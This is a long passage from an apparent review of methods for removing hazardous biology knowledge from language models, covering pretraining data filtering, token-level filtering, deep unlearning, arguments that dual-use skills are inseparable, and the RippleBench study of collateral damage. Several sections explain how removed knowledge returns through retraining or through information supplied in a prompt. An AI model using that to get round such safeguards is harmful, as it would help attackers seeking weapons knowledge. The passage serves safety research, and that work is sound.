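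The amounts removed from the real training data give a better idea of precision. The keyword list removed 8.42% of some 410 million documents. When the team added the classifier and removed only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, the share fell to 0.94%. If the classifier was right, roughly eight in nine of the documents the keyword list removed were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. Even with the classifier, the filter at a stricter setting removed articles on oil prices and a college basketball tournament that mentioned the pandemic. It also removed research on bowel disease and transplant rejection, which a developer would have more reason to keep.

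### What the filtered models knew

The main comparison has two filtered models, which the team calls weak and strong. (These are not the weak and strict filters of the Wikipedia experiment.) Both filters used only the keyword list for the first 500 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific text. For these, the strong filter still used only the list, while the weak filter removed a document only if both the list and the classifier rejected it. The table gives accuracy in percent, and chance is 25% in every column.

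| Model | WMDP biology, all questions | Without guessable questions | Options scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |

The table has extra WMDP columns because a model can score well on the test without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, scores 46%. The second column leaves out 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone. For the third column, the team showed the model each question without its options and recorded which of the four answers it gave the highest probability.

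With the answer options hidden, both filters reduced scores on hazardous biology to about chance. With the options visible, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. To check whether the filtered models were merely unused to multiple-choice questions, the team trained one of them on nearly 100,000 such questions from other subjects. Its score rose by 2 points, as did the unfiltered model's after the same training, so the gap seems to reflect missing knowledge.

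The weak filter left MMLU accuracy unchanged, and the strong filter lowered it by only 1.7 points while discarding a twelfth of the documents. In a blog post on EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project, the team calls this surprising and concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

That conclusion is better supported for general knowledge than for biology. *Deep Ignorance* scores ordinary biology separately, using the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU, but plots the scores without giving figures. It describes the effects of filtering on general abilities as minor, but its claim of no apparent net harm covers only abilities outside biology. It also leaves virology and medical genetics out of the biology score because both overlap heavily with WMDP. That is reasonable if they count as part of the target. But virology was the subject in which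 Zephyr-7B's score collapsed when Li and colleagues edited the model, and *Deep Ignorance* doesn't show whether filtering would have preserved any virology knowledge.

The design is also somewhat circular. The terms on the list came from the same collection of papers as the WMDP questions, so the filter was well matched to the test. A developer would have to decide which biology is acceptable, but O'Brien and colleagues say they avoided this problem by taking WMDP as the target.

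Circuit Breakers, applied to the unfiltered model after training, did about as well on these tests. The main advantage of filtering was its resistance to later retraining, although a filtered model could still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

The same month, Anthropic published a similar experiment with a gentler filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of identifying it, from matching names on a list to prompting a large language model.

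The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless ones. The best classifier on these documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of harmful content. It had an F1 score of 0.96 but cost too much to run over a whole training set. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and was cheap enough to use.

Chen and colleagues also combined the two into a two-step filter, but a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. The filter's high F1 on synthetic documents was a poor guide to how well it would work on real ones, so they used the small classifier alone.

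With this filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, which is correct if one counts only the part above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little hazardous knowledge for filtering to remove. By the same formula, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% and 46% of the lead over chance on the full set of biology questions, though the two experiments used different models and covered different subjects.

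At the chosen threshold, the filter did not significantly lower accuracy on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, which served as the nearest neighbours. Chen and colleagues had found that these suffered most when a filter removed too much. Scores for MMLU as a whole, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly either. These results suggest that a filter can remove some weapons knowledge without measurably harming school and college science. But two-thirds of the measured weapons knowledge remained, so they do not show what happens to the neighbours when a filter removes nearly all of it.

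### Filtering single tokens

Both experiments kept or discarded whole documents, which is a crude way to filter. A long history of a city may have one paragraph about a plague, and removing that paragraph would mean discarding the whole history. Keeping the history leaves the paragraph in the training data, where even scattered phrases can teach a model something. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from English web pages that happened to quote it.

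Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, decided what to filter token by token. They removed medicine and tried to keep biology. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to learn enough dangerous knowledge for a test to detect its removal. Medicine and biology are a good test of fine separation because few subjects are closer to medicine than biology is.

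They tried two ways of removing a token. The first, **loss masking**, leaves the text as it is but ignores the model's errors on medical tokens:

loss = sum of −*kₜ* ln *pₜ* over the tokens

Here *pₜ* is the probability the model gave to token *t*, and *kₜ* is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. The second method, **token replacement**, also swaps every medical token in the input for one fixed placeholder. In the sentence "She had to insert the catheter before lunch", loss masking never trains the model to predict "insert the catheter", but the model still receives those words as input when it predicts "before lunch". Under replacement, it receives three placeholders instead. Masking keeps sentences coherent but may let the model learn a little about medical words from their surroundings. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

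### Labelling tokens

Labels for single words are much scarcer than labels for documents, so Rathi and Radford made their own. They took a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model, had Claude describe each of its patterns, and kept 600 that concerned medicine. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these patterns, or if it activated at least one, even weakly, and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule catches phrases such as "insert the catheter", where only "catheter" is medical by itself.

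Running the autoencoder over the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a small classifier on labels from the autoencoder. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can mean an infection or malware. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on educational web pages, the kind of text the researchers trained their models on.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the labelling error rate made filtering much less effective. Gradient routing is meant to address this weakness. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing far more text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but in Rathi and Radford's tests, on models with up to 521 million weights, aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything.

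Coarse labels did less harm than wrong ones. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly worse than one trained on labels for individual tokens. This is useful for hazardous biology, which may lack ready-made autoencoder patterns suitable for labelling tokens.

### Tokens against documents

To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights at a range of thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They did this once with the token classifier and once with a document classifier built on the same small model, then plotted loss on medical papers against loss on biology papers. At any given medical loss, the token-filtered models had the lower biology loss, so token filtering removed medical skill with less damage to biology.

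The scoring method could make the model's biology look better preserved than it was. Before measuring the loss, Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from the biology papers, using the same labelling method they had used to build the filter. Words that could belong to either subject, such as the name of a disease in a cell biology paper, therefore counted as medicine, and the biology score would not show any damage to the model's grasp of them. The multiple-choice results for their larger models are a better check, because those questions did not have tokens removed in this way.

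### What a 7000-fold slowdown means

The paper's most striking number comes from a series of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. For the largest, token replacement produced a **compute slowdown** of more than 7000 on medicine, against about 30 for document filtering. The definition is:

compute slowdown = (computing power used to train the filtered model) ÷ (computing power an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss)

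The slowdown is the inverse of the compute ratio used in the work on removable modules. A slowdown of 30 is a ratio of 0.033, or a compute penalty of about 97%, and a slowdown of 7000 is a penalty of 99.99%. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

The gap between token and document filtering is much smaller in loss than in slowdown. If loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.1, as in the earlier example, a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss 1.4 times as high as the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 7000 would mean one 2.4 times as high. A slowdown of 7000 therefore does not mean that the model was 7000 times worse at medicine. The slowdown also does not measure how much retraining it would take to restore medicine, which Rathi and Radford measured separately.

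They also found that the slowdown grows with the size of the model. As with the removable modules of Roland and colleagues, this doesn't mean that larger models know less of the removed subject, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose that loss on medical text follows one power law for unfiltered models and a flatter one for filtered models, where *C* is computing power and *b* is smaller than *a*:

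unfiltered loss = *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

filtered loss = *B* × *C*^(−*b*)

Finding the amount of compute at which an unfiltered model matches the filtered one, and dividing, gives:

slowdown = (*B*/*A*)^(1/*a*) × *C*^(1 − *b*/*a*)

The last exponent is positive, so the slowdown increases with *C*. But as long as *b* is above zero, the filtered loss still falls, so filtered models get better at medicine as they grow, though more slowly than unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford report this pattern, with flatter curves for filtered models on medical text.

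The figure of 7000 is also less certain than the trend. Each model in the series was trained on an amount of data proportional to its size, so training compute grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. A model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute used for 1.8 billion weights would have about 22 million weights, well below the smallest in the series. The figure may therefore depend on extrapolating the line for unfiltered models beyond the sizes tested.

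### Answers to medical questions

Rathi and Radford point out another drawback of loss as a measure. Loss masking works directly on the model's predictions of medical tokens, so a high loss on those tokens might show only that the model never practised producing them. They therefore trained their largest models to answer questions and tested them in two other ways.

On multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored close to chance. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the US exam and on the medical subjects in MMLU. They did about as well as it did on the subjects they were meant to keep. Token filtering slightly lowered accuracy on biology and had no effect on other sciences or non-science subjects.

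The small loss in biology is the paper's most informative result on how finely a skill can be removed. Among the subjects meant to be kept, only biology, the closest to medicine, lost accuracy, and it lost little even though medical accuracy fell almost to guessing. No experiment on hazardous biology has shown as clean a separation at that level of forgetting. The comparison is limited, however, because the filter counted virology and medical genetics as medicine, so it was meant to remove the two subjects that cause most trouble elsewhere. Models with 1.8 billion weights also know rather little biology to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

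In the second test, Claude judged the models' answers to commonly searched health questions. Token filtering reduced correctness tenfold according to the paper's text, and up to twentyfold according to one caption. It also made answers three to four times less relevant and coherent. One model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating the last word. Document filtering had a milder effect. All the models did about equally well on instructions unrelated to medicine.

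### Whether an ignorant model can refuse

Some of the filtered models' answers were fluent but completely false, which is dangerous if the public uses the model. A developer would want the model to decline medical questions instead. But filtering may also remove the model's ability to refuse, because it may need to know something about a subject to recognise it. Earlier work on toxic language gives this some support, since models trained on less toxic text were sometimes harder to keep from producing it.

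Rathi and Radford tested the objection by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer general instructions normally, then trying new examples of both. The model trained with token replacement refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused general instructions barely more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing general instructions almost as often as health questions.

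Their explanation is that the model doesn't need to understand medicine to refuse medical requests. It only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether a familiar word is being used offensively. In a further test that fits this account, a simple classifier using the filtered models' activations could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one using the unfiltered models', but it was noticeably worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge, which a model gets from a small set of documents, from tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge. They suspect that filtering suits only knowledge.

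The objection therefore fails when token replacement is used to remove a broad subject, but it still has some force for topics close to that subject. If refusal depends on unfamiliarity, a model might also refuse questions about biology topics that were rare in its training data. The refusal test did not check for this, because it compared health questions only with general instructions.

### One training run for each version

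Filtering adds little to the computing power needed for training, at most 0.83% in *Deep Ignorance*. The main expense is that each version of a model needs its own pretraining run. Each run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the project's pretraining was done under a $476,000 contract. Those models had 6.9 billion weights, and pretraining much larger ones costs far more.

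Filtering mistakes are hard to correct because they are built in during pretraining. If developers discover after training that the filter removed too much immunology, they have to add the missing text in further training or start again, whereas someone who edits a finished model too heavily can return to the original and try a gentler setting. Each point on a filter's trade-off curve requires a separate pretraining run, which helps explain why published comparisons at many thresholds use small models.

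Rathi and Radford suggest producing two versions with fewer resources by pretraining the filtered model first, then continuing to train a copy of it on the removed text. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer, who already has the text, but still resource-intensive for an attacker. Roland and colleagues tested much the same approach with separate LoRAs, and it matched ordinary filtering when the labels were complete.

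Developers of commercial models have published little about their data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of how much they removed or how they tested the effect. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

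## The case that some skills cannot be separated

Editing, gradient routing and filtering all depend on a boundary between a skill and its neighbours. Barez and colleagues doubt that dual-use skills always have one. Their paper is about unlearning, but if they are right, the problem affects every method because it lies in the skills themselves. Roland and colleagues support removable modules but acknowledge that clean separation of heavily overlapping skills "may be impossible regardless of method". Anthropic applies this warning to data filtering too.

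### The argument in four steps

Barez and colleagues do not number their premises, but their case amounts to this:

1. A harmful skill and a useful one draw on the same knowledge.
2. Removing that shared knowledge damages the useful skill.
3. Keeping it leaves the model with pieces from which it can reassemble the harmful skill.
4. Therefore, no method can remove the harmful skill and leave the useful one intact.

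The knowledge shared by work on vaccines and work on pathogens includes how a virus causes disease and how the immune system responds. A model needs this knowledge to help with vaccines, but may be able to use it to work out the rest of what it takes to make a pathogen.

The third premise depends on distinguishing knowledge from capabilities. Barez and colleagues treat a piece of knowledge as fairly local, like a single fact, and a capability as a combination of many pieces, often from different fields. They expect removal to be harder when the target is harder to trace to particular training data. A single training example is easier to identify than general knowledge spread over many documents or knowledge that is dangerous only when certain people use it. An ability that arises from combining ordinary language understanding with reasoning is the hardest to trace, since no document contains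 it.

They add that removal can make a model less safe. A model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may miss them in the code it writes.

The first two premises are easy to grant but prove little. Any two skills share some knowledge, if only of English, so the argument depends on how much of the harmful skill is shared. Let *B* be everything the useful skill needs and *H* everything the harmful skill needs. If *H* lies entirely inside *B*, separation is impossible. Otherwise, a developer could in principle remove the part of *H* outside *B* and leave the useful skill alone. The sceptic then has to show that the model can work out the removed part from *B*.

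### Shared principles or specialised knowledge

Some of the filtering results suggest that a good deal of *H* lies outside *B*. When Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing on medical questions but only slightly on biology. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between models trained without a subject and ordinary models of the same size widened as the models grew. If general text taught most of what matters about the subject, the gap should have narrowed. But both results concern ordinary subjects, and a hazardous skill may share more with its neighbours.

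The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is closer to the real target because their filters removed much of the knowledge that WMDP tests and did little harm to general knowledge. But WMDP tests facts, and O'Brien and colleagues note that causing biological harm may also require using tools or interpreting images.

Success on WMDP is therefore much stronger evidence about the first premise than about the third. It shows that many of the facts behind the hazardous questions are not needed for school and college subjects. It doesn't show whether a model without those facts could work them out while solving a long problem, because multiple-choice questions give it little chance to do so. It also doesn't show whether the model kept the closest neighbours, such as virology.

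### Whether a model can work out what it lost

Researchers have studied reassembly most precisely with family trees. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that has forgotten that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If it still knows that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone who extracts those two facts can recover the third. (The rules in the study treat a husband's child as the wife's.) They say that a model has **deeply unlearned** a fact *k* only if:

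*k* ∉ Ω(*K* ∖ *U*, *R*)

Here *K* is the set of facts originally in the model, *U* is the set it has lost, and *R* is a set of rules such as the one about husbands and children. Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules.

In the same notation, the sceptic's third premise is that if the missing part of the harmful skill lies in Ω(*B*, *R*), removing that part achieves nothing as long as the model keeps *B*. Whether a skill is separable also depends on *R*. A model that reasons better has, in effect, more rules, so a skill that is separable in a weak model may not be separable in a strong one.

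Deep unlearning requires removing only enough related facts to break every chain of deduction that leads to the target, and there are often several ways to do this. Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. For more than half of the facts they examined, their search found between 6 and 17 different sets of facts that would be enough to remove, none containing an unnecessary fact.

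The unlearning methods did not find these sets. Wu and colleagues tested four methods of removing a single fact on four models. The methods either left the fact deducible or destroyed more than 20% of the irrelevant facts. This doesn't support the claim that separation is impossible, because sets that would have worked existed in every case. The methods also did better on larger models.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looked for such sets deliberately. They chose 100 facts about Harry Potter characters that two open models knew and could also infer by many routes. For each fact, they searched the model for supporting facts and picked the group that would be easiest to remove while still breaking every route they had found. They treated the model's confidence in a fact as the difficulty of removing it. The table shows results for one of their five unlearning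 methods, which includes a retain term.

| Forget set | Qwen3.5-27B: routes weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: routes weakened | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 55.5% | 94.8% | 38.7% | 92.6% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 94.7% | 61.3% | 99.9% | 19.6% |
| Targets and the selected facts | 88.3% | 89.1% | 58.3% | 84.4% |

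The results in the first two rows are close to the sceptic's dilemma. Sparing the supporting facts left many routes usable, and removing them all damaged the neighbours, very badly in Gemma. When two of the other methods removed all the supporting facts from Gemma, its scores for nearby answers and on a reasoning test fell to zero, while its MMLU accuracy fell by less than 3 points.

The third row suggests that selective removal can work for Qwen, but the evidence is less convincing for Gemma, where many routes survived. The results also look better than they should, because Wang and colleagues left the supporting facts out of the score for nearby answers. They counted losing a supporting fact as success, but the researcher in the vaccine case needs those facts. Selective removal also worked less well with more targets. For Qwen, the average score for weakened routes fell from 99% with 50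 targets to 73% with 200, and a skill such as virology depends on far more than 200 facts.

Family facts are an unusually favourable case for the sceptic, because a sibling relationship follows with certainty from two facts about parents. Very little of biology can be deduced from a textbook that way, and people learned most of it by experiment. A model recovering a missing skill would have to guess from incomplete evidence.

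Models can infer some facts that no single training example states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single example identified the city, but the model could say that it was Paris and answer questions about its food. The researchers were considering a case in which a developer deletes every statement of a dangerous fact but leaves hints scattered through other documents.

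The result gives only limited support for reassembly. The model had about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, and it already knew about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to a city it knew. A model trained on filtered data may have no such knowledge to connect the hints to. The ability was also unreliable, especially in smaller models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but both are now old.

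When *Deep Ignorance* came out, a reader raised a more general worry with its lead author, Kyle O'Brien. The reader thought a model might reconstruct dangerous knowledge from first principles, using the same reasoning that makes it useful for everything else. Language models had been bad at this kind of innovation so far, the reader conceded, but that was not expected to last. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) now similarly writes that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve. These studies neither show a model rebuilding a hazardous skill from ordinary biology nor rule it out.

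### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A model may not need to work out the removed knowledge itself, because a user can supply it in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues this with an example about animals. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. If a developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", which it needs for cats and zebras. A user can then describe a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again.

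Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning, which gives the same result as never training on the data, cannot by itself stop a model from being used for a forbidden purpose. Developers would also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs. The argument is sound for the example of tigers, where a user can supply the missing knowledge by putting a short definition in the prompt. It is harder to apply to a skill that takes years to learn, since a user who could write all of it into a prompt would hardly need the model.

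O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on their filtered models. They had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model, so filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it.

However, the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract, so the test shows that a filtered model can still find an answer in a biology passage it is given. It doesn't show that the model could combine many papers into a working plan, which would be much stronger evidence for the sceptics.

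This finding has become more important in practice since 2025. O'Brien and colleagues argued then that a model with a search tool would give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could run the same searches. O'Brien now considers this a mistake that came from focusing too much on the chatbots of that summer. Tireless agents can help an attacker use information as well as find it, just as agents that automate experiments help O'Brien enormously, even though O'Brien can already code. O'Brien also worries that *Deep Ignorance* painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering.

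### What filtering costs legitimate users

The second premise is partly a claim about how much useful ability a model loses along with the dangerous skill, and developers disagree about the amount. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt started a public discussion of this by sharing an explanation from Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic. According to Wei, Anthropic had looked into filtering out information about chemical and biological weapons and decided against relying on it. He said that removing only very specific information had a fairly small effect on the models' abilities, while removing enough to matter would probably have meant losing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models did more of their own research with tools.

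Greenblatt had already doubted a filter at another company. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. Greenblatt saw no substantial loss of ability on any biology test, including one on virology, and guessed that the filter had done very little. This fits Wei's account, but a poor filter would produce the same result even if the skill were separable.

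A *Deep Ignorance* co-author replied to Greenblatt that Wei's account left out most of the information needed to judge it. Wei had not said how much harmless knowledge the models lost for a given drop in dangerous ability, how careful the filter was, or whether Anthropic had run the experiments in full. In the co-author's own work, replacing the removed documents with extra general biology text had repaired most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The co-author agreed that crude filtering would be hard to make precise, but thought nobody yet knew how precise a better filter could be.

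The two sides also used different standards. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model with 6.9 billion weights could answer test questions. Another participant pointed out that Anthropic wanted to know whether a far more capable model, with tools, would still give meaningful help towards a weapon. A filter could easily pass the first test and fail the second. Wei's account is important because it is the only one here that concerns models of that strength, but Wei gave no measurements.

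The author also suggested accepting the loss for most people. Only a copy of the filtered model would be trained on the removed material, and only registered biologists would use it, as in Rathi and Radford's two-version plan. The author guessed that more than 99% of users would need only the filtered model, even if its knowledge of biology stopped at about the first year of a doctorate.

### How much partial separation is worth

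Giving trusted users a fuller version of the model avoids the inseparability argument without refuting it. If vaccine research cannot be separated from dangerous virology, the developer can give both to trusted users and neither to everyone else. Removable modules would make this easier by producing both versions in one training run. O'Brien and colleagues suggest another way, which makes use of the in-context weakness. A company could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. Legitimate researchers who are not among the trusted users would lose access to this knowledge.

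A second reply is that removal can be useful without being complete. Rathi and Radford's 7000-fold slowdown on medical text is one example. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering resists tampering, and they hope this is enough against people who have little data of their own. This seems a fair answer to the fourth step of the argument, that anything short of clean separation is failure. It is less persuasive when the missing information is easy to look up, because an attacker can then supply it without retraining the model.

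Most sceptics would keep removal as one safeguard among several. Barez and colleagues call unlearning one component of a broader framework, and Wei preferred the input and output classifiers that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at using hazardous information supplied in its prompt, so filtering and Circuit Breakers covered different weaknesses.

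Combining safeguards helps least with open-weight models, because a company's classifiers cannot monitor models that users run on their own computers. None of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and give it the missing information.

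## How far the damage spreads to related topics and languages

A developer who accepts partial separation still needs to know which neighbours an edit will damage. Most unlearning experiments score one or two hand-picked neighbours, or an average over everything else. Neither shows whether the damage stops at vaccines, reaches general medicine, or continues into subjects unrelated to biology. To find out, researchers have to rank the neighbours by how close they are to the target.

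### The ripple effect as a curve

Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench for this purpose. They posted it in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. Their starting point is the change in a model's score on a single topic *c*:

Δ(*c*) = (original model's accuracy on *c*) − (edited model's accuracy on *c*)

They define the **ripple effect** of an edit as a curve over distance:

*R*(*x*) = average of Δ(*c*) over all topics at distance *x* from the target

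Suppose, with invented figures, that the original model answers 70% of questions correctly at every distance. The edited model answers 40% at distance 1, 60% at distance 50 and 69% at distance 500. *R* is then 30, 10 and 1 percentage points. A developer would want *R* to be large at the target and small far away. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately don't say how quickly it should fall, because that depends on how much nearby knowledge a developer is willing to lose.

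To measure distance, they used a search tool that ranks English Wikipedia articles by their similarity to a topic. An article's distance is its position in the results. For the topic "Influenza B virus", the ranking looks like this:

| Rank | Examples of articles |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
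| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| 500 and above | Lists of films, Berkeley DB (a database program) |

The team started from the biology questions in WMDP. Claude Sonnet 4 named the main topic of each, which produced 584 seed topics. The team retrieved the 1,000 nearest articles for each seed. Claude then extracted five to ten facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. Many articles were retrieved for several seeds, so the final set has about 70,700 topics and 352,961 questions.

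### How far to trust the distances and questions

Rank is a rough measure of how closely an article relates to a topic. The 400th-nearest article to influenza may still be about influenza, whereas the ranking for a topic with few related articles reaches unrelated ones much sooner. Shared names also distort the ranking, so the nearest article to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about a music album with the same name.

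For the 2026 revision, Rinberg and colleagues paid crowd workers to check the ranking and the questions. When workers chose the closer of two topics, they agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time if one topic was among the ten nearest and the other was far away. Their agreement was no better than chance for pairs such as a topic at rank 100–250 and one at rank 500–1,000. The ranking is therefore reliable only for large differences in closeness.

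The workers also answered a sample of the easier biology questions. They got 76% right when shown the extracted facts and 48% without them, so the questions test those facts. The remaining errors may come from careless workers or faulty questions. Accuracy hardly changed with distance, so the curves are unlikely to merely reflect worse questions at some distances.

The benchmark's answer key could distort the curves, because B or C is correct for 82% of the questions. A model that always chose C would score 44%, and one that always chose A would score 10%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the differences between models, because both see the same questions. But that is true only if the edit doesn't change which letters a model favours when guessing.

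The other is overlap between the lists. An article might be six-hundredth in the list for anthrax and fifth in the list for smallpox, and the benchmark counts it at both distances. On average, each question appears in the data about eight times. Some of the damage recorded far from one target is therefore damage to topics close to another, which makes the edits look less selective than they are.

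### Eight methods on one model

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that another team had edited and released. That team had used a different method on each to try to remove the biology in WMDP. The methods were Gradient Difference, RMU, RMU with adversarial training, Circuit Breakers, ELM, TAR, PB&J and Representation Noising. ELM trains a model to imitate one without knowledge of the subject, and TAR trains a model to resist later attempts to restore what it lost. PB&J removes the target's directions from the activations, and Representation Noising pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise.

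The original model's accuracy was high at all distances, and every method lowered it most near the target. Rinberg and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing them, so their results are easier to compare by shape:

| Method | Near the target | Far from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference and TAR | More than 25% below the original | Large drop at every distance |
| ELM | Clear drop | Steady recovery with distance |
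| RMU with adversarial training | Moderate drop | Less damage than Gradient Difference or TAR |
| Circuit Breakers and PB&J | Moderate drop | Close to the original |

The damage was still visible beyond rank 50. For influenza B, that range includes the viruses that cause the common cold, which few developers would want a medical model to forget.

Circuit Breakers and PB&J look the most selective, but they also removed less near the target. The eight snapshots released from each training run show the same pattern, with methods that caused more forgetting at rank 1 also tending to do more damage at ranks 50 and 500. The methods may therefore differ mainly in how strongly they alter the model, and the curves don't compare them at equal levels of forgetting. Accuracy kept falling throughout RMU training, while under ELM it fell sharply at first and then partly recovered.

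The revised paper repeats the ELM test on three more models, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. The curves for all four models were almost identical, and Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the shape depends on the unlearning method rather than the model. The evidence for this is limited, because Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned Mistral and ELM is the only method they ran on all four. RMU may well behave differently, since Atil and colleagues found that its success varied greatly between models.

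### The gap next door to the target

Rinberg and colleagues also found that the edited models did very badly on the WMDP questions but much better on questions about the nearest Wikipedia topics. They call this the "bomb-next-door" gap, and suspect that the methods suppress particular wordings while leaving the underlying concepts mostly in place.

If so, the edits are more selective than the curves suggest, but they remove less. Although a developer would want to keep the harmless topics close to a WMDP question, other nearby topics are hazardous. The article nearest to the 2001 anthrax attacks, for example, is about anthrax as a weapon. A model that has forgotten little more than the WMDP questions would still be dangerous even though it would pass the test.

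Other evidence suggests that forgetting does spread. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it extended to the biology questions they had left unpublished. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* also reports that unlearning can remove harmful knowledge that was not in the forget set. These results may be compatible with the gap. The unpublished questions came from the same team as WMDP and probably resemble it closely, whereas RippleBench's questions come from encyclopedia articles.

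The size of the gap is hard to judge for the same reason, since the scores come from two different kinds of question. Experts wrote WMDP's questions, while Claude wrote the others and made C the correct answer 44% of the time. A model that knew nothing could score higher on Claude's questions by favouring C. Rinberg and colleagues say their crowd-worker check rules out a flaw in the benchmark, but the workers compared Claude's questions at different distances with one another, not with WMDP's. The gap also shrinks considerably when the horizontal axis shows the similarity between articles instead of their rank. WMDP scores probably overstate forgetting, but these results don't establish by how much.

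### Removing one of seven languages

Languages are easier to separate from each other than related topics are, because a text is usually in one language. Bushnaq's German edit spared French and Spanish but damaged Italian, in a model too small to write coherently. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, used a much more capable model, Llama 3 8B. They tried to remove English, German, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese in turn, and each time measured how well the model could still answer questions about a passage in each of the other six.

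They compared two methods, neither of which changes the model's weights. The first, **Neuron Adjust**, alters the values of individual neurons while the model is running. For each neuron, it records the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the values on text in the language to forget (*f*) and on text to retain (*r*). If a new value *v* looks more typical of the language to forget, the method will probably replace it with:

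*v*′ = *μᵣ* − *σᵣ* × (*v* − *μ_f*)/*σ_f*

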